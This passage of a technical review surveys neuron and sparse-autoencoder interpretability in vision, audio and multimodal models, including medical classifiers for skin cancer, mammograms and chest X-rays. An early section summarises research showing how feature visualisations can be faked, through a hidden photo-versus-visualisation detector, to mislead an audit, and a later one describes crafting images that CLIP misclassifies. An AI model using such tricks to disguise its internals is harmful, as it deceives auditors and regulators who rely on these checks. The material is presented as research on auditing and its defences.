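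Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT groups sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the few that activate any direction most strongly tend to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so these top sentences differ between datasets. They recommend testing on several datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues think looking only at the sentences with the strongest activations is another cause.

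*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem may not affect some neurons. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently across contexts. Its examples come from The Pile, a mixture of many text collections, with each neuron's examples drawn from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

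### Visualisations that a developer can fake

Researchers can also use a picture to show what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. The result might be a tangle of feathers, which suggests the neuron responds to feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built image classifiers whose units have misleading visualisations. They added a small detector that distinguished photos from visualisations with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photo, and one that responds to doughnuts when the input is a visualisation, so visualising it shows doughnuts even though it responds only to feathers in photos. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique,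 the researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer look almost the same without any loss of accuracy.

They mention that a company might want to hide something from a regulator's audit, but consider this rarely plausible. An auditor could defend against the feather trick by also running ordinary photos through the model, because the altered unit still responds to feathers in photos. Tests on generated images, such as *CoSy*, might be open to a similar trick if a developer could train a detector for those images.

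Geirhos and colleagues also tested unaltered classifiers. If a visualisation shows what a "cat" unit responds to, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photos of cats do. But they found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from photos. They also proved that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network. They still consider feature visualisation useful, and hope their results will lead to more reliable versions.

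### Checks for sound and for mixed inputs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images or text alone. The 19 studies in Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's framework cover only vision and language, and both *CoSy* and the crowdsourced study are limited to image models. In their survey on language models, Feldhus and Kopf list describing units that respond to several modalities as future work.

For audio models, Wu and colleagues could check their labels objectively only on output neurons, so they rated the descriptions of hidden neurons themselves. For vision-language models, Xu and colleagues compared predicted activations with real ones, but scored images and text separately. Neither approach tests one description on photos, recordings and sentences together.

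The framework would work for sound, since an activation vector can have an entry for each recording just as it can for each photo. The concept vector would be harder to obtain, because a crowd worker can pick out the dogs among 15 photos at a glance but has to listen to 15 recordings one by one. Two workers may also disagree about which voices sound nervous. A speech generator could produce the same sentence in an angry voice and a calm one, but the test would then cover only synthetic anger.

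With mixed inputs, a single score can hide a complete failure in one modality. Suppose a probing dataset has 100 angry sentences, 10 angry recordings and many calm examples of both, and a neuron is active on every angry sentence and nothing else. The description "anger" has a high IoU of 100/110, or 0.91, but the IoU is 1 for text and 0 for recordings. An insurer that used this description to explain a rating of a caller's voice would be citing a neuron that doesn't respond to voices. Developers would need to score the description separately for each modality to catch this.

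## Is the single neuron the right unit to explain?

A single neuron is a real part of the model, but it often responds to several unrelated things, as the LLaVA neuron for doughnuts and carrots does. Many researchers therefore prefer to explain features, the units of a sparse autoencoder, because they are usually easier to describe. But the autoencoder is a second network, and its features can change when someone retrains it. Other researchers explain neurons in groups. Hardly anyone has compared the two approaches on multimodal models, so the choice depends largely on what the explanation is for.

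### Three sounds in two neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AudioSAE*. According to this hypothesis, a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction, a particular combination of activations, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three sounds:

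| Sound | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Laughter | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Coughing | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic because its activation is 0.5 for both shouting and laughter. The next layer can still separate the sounds by taking the inner product of a clip's activations with each row of the table. For a shout, the inner product is about 1 with the shouting row and −0.5 with each of the other rows. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, only the value for shouting remains.

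This fails when the sounds coincide. If someone shouts and laughs at once, the activations add up to (0, 1), and the inner products for shouting and laughter are both 0.5, half what they should be. If all three sounds occur together, the activations cancel out and the layer represents nothing. A model loses little from this if the concepts rarely coincide. If each sound occurs independently in 1% of clips, two or more coincide in only about 3 clips in 10,000.

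Superposition can also make tests of a single neuron misleading. Someone describing Neuron 2 from the clips that activate it most would say that it responds to shouting and laughter. But setting Neuron 2 to zero would leave those two sounds at three-quarters of their strength and erase coughing.

### The CLIP neuron for yachts and convertibles

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found clear cases of single neurons that encode unrelated concepts. They learned little from the usual measurements of neurons in CLIP's image encoder. The feed-forward layers' direct contribution to the output is nearly the same for every image, and deactivating one neuron changes little because others encode the same concept.

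They therefore measured the second-order effect, what a neuron adds to the output through the attention heads of all later layers. At each position, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the attention weight a later head gives that position and by a fixed vector calculated from the model's parameters. They then summed the results over positions, heads and layers. The measure leaves out effects that pass through other feed-forward neurons.

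Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of a whole layer with their averages, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Replacing the activations themselves, as in ordinary deactivation, left accuracy at 52.3%, even though it is the bigger intervention. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing neurons.

Each neuron had a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so the researchers could approximate each direction by a weighted sum of texts. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the main texts described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds. Using single words instead, they got "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" (a convertible car).

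The researchers then used such overlaps to create pictures that CLIP would misclassify, such as dogs classified as deer. They took the 100 neurons that mattered most for telling the two animals apart and found 25 words that those neurons linked to deer. A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with some of the things those words described, and an image generator drew 100 pictures. After the researchers removed unsuitable pictures by hand, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 as deer. For four other pairs, such as ships classified as trucks, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. With randomly chosen neurons, it was never above 1.3.

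Most of the pictures still got the right label, so this is a weak attack, but the results suggest that the overlaps cause some errors. The overlaps would also make explanations misleading. If one neuron in the insurer's tool responded to both a trembling voice and a bad phone line, the insurer might tell a caller that her voice had trembled when the neuron was responding to the line.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

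A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions. Its input *x* is most often the running vector after a layer. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, give the basic version:

features: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE learns the parameters W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the vector and its reconstruction. The second part penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

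In the two-neuron layer, an SAE with one feature per neuron would need activations of 0.87 and 0.5 to represent a shout, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A feature pointing in the direction of shouting would need a single activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours features that match the three sounds, provided the sounds rarely coincide.

Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest features for each input. Another variant, the Matryoshka SAE, also trains small subsets of its features to reconstruct the vector on their own, which encourages those subsets to capture broad concepts. The number of features is usually a multiple of the length of *x*, and this multiple is called the expansion factor.

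### Features with one meaning in CLIP

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much SAEs reduce polysemanticity in CLIP. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. They measured similarity with a separate image model, DINOv2.

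Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on each of two koala photos and 0.1 on a photo of a car. The koala photos have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the car photo. The weights are 1 for the koala pair and 0.1 for each koala-car pair, so the score is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If the car photo activated the unit as strongly as the koala photos did, the score would be 0.9 / 3 = 0.30.

The table gives the scores for Matryoshka SAEs that were trained on CLIP's final output, a vector of 768 numbers, and have about 20 active features per image. The last column is the share of that vector's variation that the SAE reproduces.

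| Units | Best score | Average score | Worst score | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 raw numbers, no SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 768 features | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 3,072 features | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 12,288 features | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 features | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

Even the SAE with 768 features did much better than the raw numbers, so the improvement does not come only from having more units. But the paper's main comparison uses the best unit in each set, and the average feature scored far lower than the best one. Making the SAE very large raised the best score but lowered the average.

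The baseline is also weak. The raw units are single numbers in CLIP's output, not feed-forward neurons, and they all scored almost the same. Their average score was 0.01 when similarity was measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 when it was measured with CLIP. Both figures are probably the typical similarity of two random photos. A raw unit is rarely at its minimum, so nearly every pair of images counts towards its score, even if its strongest images are all alike. An SAE feature is zero on most images by design, which gives it an advantage in this test.

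The score usually agrees with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement rose from 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to over 90% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

The features also affect what a multimodal model generates. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after LLaVA's image encoder, gave the model a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of one feature, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils. When they set a "knife" feature to a negative value, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photo but still described the strawberries beside them.

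### Features in audio models

In *AR&amp;D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the backbone of Qwen2-Audio with about 118,000 clips of everyday sounds and emotional speech. To find typical clips for a feature, they multiplied its mean activation by the share of positions where it was active. The mean alone would be a poor guide, because a very short burst of activation can raise it without covering a complete sound.

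They then named the feature from captions of those clips, much as Wu and colleagues did for audio neurons. Experts listened to clips for 50 concepts and rated the names 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.1 for names based on raw numbers of the running vector. Features also worked better than raw units for steering. Changing "happy" features made the model answer "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings and 68% of sad ones, compared with 13% and 8% when raw units were changed.

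These results are promising for emotion recognition, but Faisal and colleagues named only the 5,000 features that scored best for having one meaning. Their highest score was about 9.3, compared with 1.1 for the best raw unit, but we can't infer much about the average feature from that. They also don't report testing whether steering damaged other abilities, such as transcription, and their baseline was again the running vector. Lin and colleagues had already steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards "happy" with groups of feed-forward neurons, so steering emotion doesn't require an SAE.

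Aparin and colleagues studied two speech encoders, HuBERT and Whisper, with 6,144 features per layer. They found features for laughter, whispering, sighs, and the beginning and end of speech. Whisper has a known fault of sometimes detecting speech in recordings that have none. Steering 100 features cut these false detections from 37% to 11% of non-speech recordings, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as strongly removed nearly all the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98%.

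An SAE doesn't solve the problem of naming sounds. Aparin and colleagues found a feature that was active on the syllable "ba", but their automatic method described it as "a man is speaking". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this kind of difficulty to current audio models, which describe features less reliably than language models describe patterns in text. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to another kind of audio model, codecs, which are networks that compress sound. It also explores steering a speaker's age, gender and accent.

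### Tracking what a language model learns from images

Features can also show what changes when a text-only model learns to process images. Naghashyar and colleagues studied LLaVA-More, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They took SAEs that other researchers had trained on the text-only Llama and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations. Each feature kept its place in the SAE, so they could compare its direction before and after this training.

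The researchers looked for features that were active on images and whose directions had changed more than most. About 5% of over a million features met both conditions. Some of these were active more often on questions about position, such as what is behind or to the left of something, than on general questions about images. The researchers screened out features that responded only to the wording and traced the activation of the rest to a small number of attention heads in the middle layers.

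This is useful evidence about where spatial reasoning develops. However, a feature's direction can change because the model changed or because the SAE had more training. SAEs trained on image positions changed so much in the early layers that Naghashyar and colleagues based their comparison on SAEs trained only on text positions.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE never reproduces its input exactly. In Pach and colleagues' table, between a fifth and a third of the variation is lost, and more is lost when fewer features are active. With one active feature per image, the SAE reproduced only 31% of the variation, but the average score for having a single meaning rose to 0.37. With 50 active features, it reproduced 75%, but the score fell to 0.07.

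Naghashyar and colleagues got much closer reconstructions, especially for text. SAEs trained on text positions missed 0.5% of the variation on average, and those trained on image positions missed 3.7%. If the missing part contains something that affected the answer, an explanation based on features will leave it out.

The features also depend on chance. Aparin and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the same HuBERT activations, changing only the random starting weights, and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. The share was 7% in layer 1, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. An auditor who retrained a provider's SAE might therefore not find the "hesitation" feature that the provider had cited to a caller.

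The number of separate reasons an explanation lists also depends partly on the size of the SAE. A feature in a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one, so "angry voice" might become "shouting", "clipped speech" and "insults". The researcher chooses the size, and there is no obviously correct choice.

One concept can also be spread over many features. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, 19% of the total, to make the letter "A" unrecognisable in recordings of people reading out the alphabet. Other vowels remained recognisable until the team had removed more than 27%, so the features did separate the sounds, but with far more than one feature per sound. Erasing a speaker's accent required removing about 2,000 features.

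A more basic objection is that an SAE explains a substitute for the model, because the original model never computes the SAE's features. Putting the SAE's reconstruction into Whisper raised its word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.2%, but a substitute that performs almost as well may still produce its answers in a different way. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) also reports that SAEs have done poorly in some tests of cause and effect.

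### Explaining neurons in groups

Neurons avoid several of these problems. They are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, and everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons. If a developer trains a text model further on images, the neurons keep their positions, so researchers can compare their stored vectors before and after without an SAE. Polysemanticity remains the main objection, but it is less serious if researchers explain groups of neurons that are active together.

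Shafran and colleagues find such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer on many tokens and arrange them in a matrix *A*, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to *A*:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of *Z* represents a group and lists how much each neuron belongs to it. The method keeps only the largest entries, so most neurons are left out of each group. *Y* lists how strongly each group is present on each token, and its entries can't be negative. In the two-neuron layer, the column for the shouting group would have 0.87 for Neuron 1 and 0.5 for Neuron 2. Neuron 2 would also belong to the other two groups, but this overlap isn't a problem because each description applies to a whole group.

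A group's effect is the sum of its neurons' write vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's entry in *Z*, so it is easy to calculate. *Y* also shows directly which tokens the method used to form the group, and a language model can write the group's description from those tokens.

The tests covered three text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B. For each description, the researchers generated five sentences that fitted it and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The groups did about as well as large public SAEs and better than SAEs with the same number of features and the same training data. Shafran and colleagues also report that their groups steered the model towards a concept better than the public SAEs did.

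Related groups often share neurons. For example, the groups for different weekdays have a common core, and each has a few neurons of its own that promote one day or suppress another. When the researchers applied the method again to the groups themselves, narrow concepts such as JavaScript and Python combined into "programming".

Grouping shares some drawbacks with SAEs, though. *ZY* only approximates the activations, the researchers have to choose the number of groups, and the result depends on the texts they used and may depend on the random starting values. But the groups are more directly tied to the model than SAE features are, because each one is a combination of existing neurons whose effects anyone can calculate from the weights.

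### Attribution graphs with automatic descriptions

Attribution graphs trace the route from the input to the answer. Researchers usually built them from SAE features because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use neurons instead, citing their earlier finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a graph of neurons can be about as sparse as one of SAE features.

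Their system, ADAG, automates the whole process for text models:

1. It computes a gradient score for each neuron and keeps those with a large enough effect on the most likely next tokens.
2. For each remaining neuron, it computes which input tokens caused the activation and which output tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses.
3. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions score zero for similarity, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group.
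4. Language models describe each group's inputs and outputs and score the descriptions by how well they predict the actual effects.

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about state capitals. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Deactivating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Deactivating a group for naming a capital city changed the top answer to "Texas". These changes fit the descriptions well, because the model shifted towards another state when the first group was deactivated and named the state instead of its capital when the second was. Most other groups had little effect when deactivated on their own.

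On eight hand-picked groups, the automatic descriptions of inputs were about as accurate as a human expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of outputs were more accurate (0.81 compared with 0.65). A language model did the scoring in both cases, which may have favoured descriptions written by another language model.

ADAG also relies partly on a substitute, because it treats the model's non-linear functions as fixed multipliers when it computes the gradients. Its scores therefore come from a simplified version of the model. The deactivation tests are stronger evidence because they used the real model.

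For a model like Qwen2.5-Omni, a similar graph could connect a stretch of the recording to a group of neurons and then to the answer "Angry". That would come much closer to explaining one caller's rating than a list of separate neurons would. But ADAG's published tests used only text, and a graph for audio would also need reliable descriptions of sounds.

### Which unit to use

SAE features are probably the better choice for finding out what a multimodal model represents. Their descriptions have done well with human judges for both images and audio, and a developer can search the features for things nobody thought to test, such as a voice tool's sensitivity to accents. The features miss a small part of the activations, but this matters less in such a search, as long as the developer doesn't treat them as a complete list.

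Groups of neurons are the better unit for explaining a single decision. The explanation can refer to parts that the model used, and a regulator with a copy of the model can deactivate those parts without the provider's SAE. The groups may depend on the examples used to form them, so the provider would have to disclose which neurons each group contains.

The evidence on steering is harder to compare. Neuron groups did better than SAE features in text models, while SAE features did better than raw running-vector units in Qwen2-Audio. The raw units are a poor substitute for neurons because, unlike these units, each feed-forward neuron has its own non-linear function, which makes the model more likely to use it as a separate unit. A fairer comparison would test SAE features and groups of feed-forward neurons on the same recordings in Qwen2-Audio, and ideally also measure the damage to transcription.

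## What have these methods found in medical and other high-stakes systems?

The best-documented case is a skin-cancer classifier that partly based its diagnoses on plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Researchers identified neurons that responded to them, but deleting those neurons barely helped, and only retraining greatly reduced the problem. Studies of models that read mammograms and chest X-rays have found features that match real medical findings, and at least one that responds to irrelevant background. None of these studies tested whether the explanations helped doctors make better decisions, and none covered speech or driving.

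### A skin-cancer classifier that relied on plasters

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examined a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which they had trained to tell melanoma from other skin lesions in close-up photos. The photos came from ISIC 2019, a public dataset. Their tool, SemanticLens, labels neurons with the help of a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. For each of the 512 neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, it takes the 20 test photos that activate the neuron most, crops them to the relevant part and averages the crops' CLIP vectors. It then compares this average with the vector of each possible label:

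alignment = cos(neuron, label) − cos(neuron, empty label)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler", 0.21 to "ragged border" and 0.24 to an empty label. Its alignment is 0.06 with "ruler" and −0.03 with "ragged border", so SemanticLens labels it "ruler". A neuron that matches no label better than the empty one stays unlabelled.

Dreyer and colleagues listed signs that a good classifier should use, following dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). They also listed things that earlier studies had reported in skin photos and that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, including hairs, ink marks, rulers and plasters.

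Some of the classifier's neurons responded to medically relevant signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, which can indicate melanoma. But neuron 403 responded to the scale bar of a ruler, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. The researchers measured how much each neuron mattered by working backwards from the output score, dividing it among the neurons layer by layer. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it.

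The dataset probably explains why. None of the test photos with red skin or a plaster showed a melanoma, and if the same is true of the training photos, a plaster reliably indicated that the lesion was not a melanoma. Using this shortcut doesn't lower the classifier's test score, but it could cause the classifier to miss a melanoma in a patient wearing a plaster.

### Deleting the neurons compared with retraining

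Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. They first set 40 of the 512 neurons to zero, choosing those with labels such as "ruler" or "plaster". Separately, they retrained the classifier on altered data. They looked at the photos that most activated the unwanted neurons, removed photos containing objects such as rulers and plasters from the training data, and added such objects to other photos at random so that these objects no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

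Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on test photos without these objects. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set has only 2,533 photos, so this gain is at most 35 photos. The test and training photos also came from the same dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would do in another hospital.

A second test measured how much the classifier still relied on the shortcuts. The researchers cut rulers and plasters out of some test photos and pasted them into others, and gave some photos a red tint. Deleting 40 neurons left the classifier almost as easy to mislead as before. The red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive to all three changes. Other neurons probably carried the same information, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP, so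 the classifier could still use the shortcuts after the labelled neurons were deleted.

The red tint made the classifier less accurate on lesions that aren't melanomas, which is a little odd. If red skin counts towards "not melanoma", the tint should have made it more accurate. But the tint also covered the lesion, whose colour is a legitimate diagnostic sign, so this test may partly measure how the classifier reacts to an unusual lesion colour. The ruler and plaster tests are easier to interpret.

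### Mammograms and a feature for the background

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) looked for similar problems in Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. He used VinDr-Mammo, a dataset of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with annotations marking masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that can indicate cancer). The units in this study are the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, which Nakka calls "latent neurons". Replacing the image encoder's final activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered AUC by less than 2%.

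Nakka ranked the features by their average activation on images with and without the finding. Setting all but the top ten for each group to zero nearly preserved the original AUC in several cases. Deactivating more than ten caused a sharp drop. These results are encouraging because a radiologist could inspect 20 features but not 16,384.

One of the most active features for calcifications, number 15699, responded to a background region. It was about as active on mammograms without calcifications as on those with them, and further training of Mammo-CLIP on this task didn't change that. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant background. The evidence is weak, since a feature that is equally active in both groups can't help tell them apart. It may supply a constant value that the classifier needs, as the five critical neurons in LLaVA-1.5 may do. Nakka deactivated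 features only in groups, so the effect of 15699 alone is unknown, and he didn't test a correction.

He also checked whether the features were active in the right place. For each of the top ten, he drew boxes around the areas with the strongest 5% of activations and compared them with the annotated regions. He counted an IoU of at least 0.25 as a match. The table gives the average score of the ten features, where 1 is perfect.

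| Finding | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Mass | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Further training helped, but the scores are still low. They also conflict with Nakka's description of the heat maps. He writes that seven of the ten calcification features were strongly active inside the marked region and that the mass features matched poorly, but the mass features have the better average score. One possible reason is that calcifications can be tiny, so a box around the strongest 5% of activations may contain one and still be far too large to count as a match.

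### Chest X-ray reports written from features

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, went further and made the features part of the product. Their system, SAE-Rad, writes radiology reports in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns a chest X-ray into one vector, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a few active features out of 49,152.
2. To describe a feature, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the reports that radiologists wrote about the X-rays that activate it most.
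3. For a new X-ray, the system collects the descriptions of all features above a certain activation.
4. The language model combines these descriptions into a report.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on 239,931 X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset and tested the system on 3,403 others. The table compares it with two other report-writing models, CheXagent and MAIRA-2, and with copying the report of the most similar training image. RadFact uses a language model to check each sentence against the radiologist's report. The last column shows how well the reports identify 14 common findings. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

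| System | RadFact | 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

SAE-Rad did better than CheXagent on the common findings and about as well on RadFact, but clearly worse than MAIRA-2. But a reader can trace SAE-Rad's statements back to active features, which an ordinary report-writing model doesn't allow.

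Abdulaal and colleagues call SAE-Rad "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. This claim is too strong, because the feature descriptions come from other patients' reports. If most patients with a pacemaker also have an enlarged heart, the description of a "pacemaker" feature may mention both. SAE-Rad could then report an enlarged heart in a patient who has only the pacemaker. The language model could also make mistakes when it combines the descriptions.

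The researchers tested two feature descriptions by training an image generator to draw an X-ray from the encoder's vector, then changing one feature's activation. Raising the "pacemaker" feature added a pacemaker to the picture, and lowering it removed the pacemaker. The feature for an enlarged heart worked the same way. This is good evidence for those two descriptions, but it leaves the other features untested.

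In a separate comparison, giving the language model the reason for the scan and the patient's earlier reports raised the RadFact score from 32.7 to 38.5. But some statements in the new report may then come from the earlier reports rather than from features of the current X-ray.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model adapted to radiology, to understand and possibly steer it.

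Features learned from everyday photos are a poor substitute for features learned from medical images. *NeuronEye* (2026) describes a system that selects groups of features relevant to a question and uses them to help a vision-language model answer it. The system's autoencoder was trained on a general collection of questions about photos. On medical images, adding the system lowered the model's accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%, and by 2.8 points on questions about diagnosing a disease. The paper attributes the drop to missing medical concepts. This result gives hospitals reason to be wary of explanations that rely on a general-purpose autoencoder.

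### Telling a model to answer as an expert doctor

Developers of medical chatbots often instruct a language model to answer as a particular kind of doctor. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such instructions change how the model reasons or only how it writes. They first compared accuracy on three sets of medical exam questions, using text-only Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Telling a model that it was a medical student, a surgeon or an expert doctor usually changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

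Liang and colleagues then examined "neurons" in three of the Qwen2.5 models, using the word for single numbers in the running vector rather than feed-forward neurons. For each role, they found the four layers that the instruction changed most and zeroed the 5% of numbers that changed most. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Zeroing the numbers chosen for one role lowered accuracy about as much for another role. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't have separate reasoning paths for different roles.

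This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. As with Lin and colleagues' lists of emotion neurons, the most variable numbers could rank near the top every time, making the lists nearly identical, so that swapping them would make no difference. The strength of the intervention is also unclear, because a table in the paper lists an accuracy drop of 46 points for the same settings, about nine times the drops reported in the text.

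The accuracy test was already enough to answer the practical question. A hospital can check whether the instruction "you are an expert doctor" makes a model's answers more reliable by asking the same questions with and without it.

### What the internal view added to simpler checks

Researchers can also audit medical classifiers without examining neurons. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes how researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford audited five melanoma classifiers using counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show which attributes influence the prediction. All five relied at least partly on medically meaningful signs, such as darker pigmentation and more colours. The results were more mixed for melanomas that classifiers had missed.

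Pasting rulers and plasters into photos would have revealed much of what SemanticLens found in the skin-cancer classifier. Both were already known problems, so a tester could have done this without examining any neurons. The study's own pasted photos provided its strongest evidence, because they showed that deleting neurons hadn't solved the problem. But an ordinary subgroup test couldn't have measured how often the classifier misses melanomas in patients with plasters, because the test set had no such patients.

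SemanticLens did make it easier to find the training photos that had caused the problem, and retraining depended partly on removing them. Its greater advantage is that it can find cues nobody thought to test. Dreyer and colleagues showed this on a classifier of everyday photos. When they inspected neurons that mattered for the answer "ox" but matched none of their labels, they found that these neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. These often appeared with oxen in the training photos.

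The researchers then tested the classifier on generated pictures without an ox. A single cue rarely misled it. But when a picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time. Someone who masked one part of a photo at a time might have missed this, because the effect became large only when the cues appeared together.

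For the insurer's voice tool, the two approaches would work best together. A developer could look for neurons that respond to unexpected sounds, such as the hum of a bad phone line, then add that hum to clean recordings and see whether the ratings change.

### Explaining one patient's result

Most of this evidence concerns general flaws in a model, which may not have changed a particular patient's result. Suppose the skin classifier gives a lesion photographed beside a ruler a melanoma score of 0.80, and editing out the ruler lowers the score to 0.77. The ruler contributed, but the classifier would have flagged possible melanoma without it. For another patient, the score might fall from 0.55 to 0.40, in which case the ruler could have changed the result.

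*Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a way to divide one patient's predicted breast-cancer risk among features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% with neither of two features, 30% with only feature A, 20% with only feature B and 60% with both. Adding A first raises the risk by 20 points, and adding it after B raises it by 40, so A's Shapley value is 30 points. B's is 20 points, the average of 10 and 30. The two values add up to the full 50-point increase, so this method avoids counting the same influence twice, which can happen with gradient scores.

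The system then maps the highest-ranking features onto the mammogram to show where they were active. This is much closer to what a patient or doctor would want than a list of the model's general weaknesses. It still depends on correct descriptions of the features and on an autoencoder that doesn't leave out anything important. The values also have to be estimated, because thousands of features produce far too many combinations to try them all.

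When the suspected cause is visible, editing the patient's own image is a useful second check. For example, if the explanation attributes the score to a ruler, but removing the ruler from the image hardly changes the score, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Whether doctors make better decisions

A correct explanation could still be useless to a doctor, or even harmful. Dreyer and colleagues' user studies had more than 200 participants, but they were crowd workers who judged whether sets of everyday images had a clear common theme. In the SAE-Rad study, one radiologist assessed 165 sentences from 30 reports. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits than those by the other systems and had roughly half the rate of significant errors. This is promising for the reports, but the study didn't compare doctors' decisions with and without the features.

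Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, studied dermatologists who received explanations in medical terms rather than descriptions of neurons. According to the title, the explanations increased trust and confidence. That is good only if the system is reliable. If the classifier has labelled a melanoma benign because of a plaster in the image, a more trusting doctor is more likely to accept the mistake.

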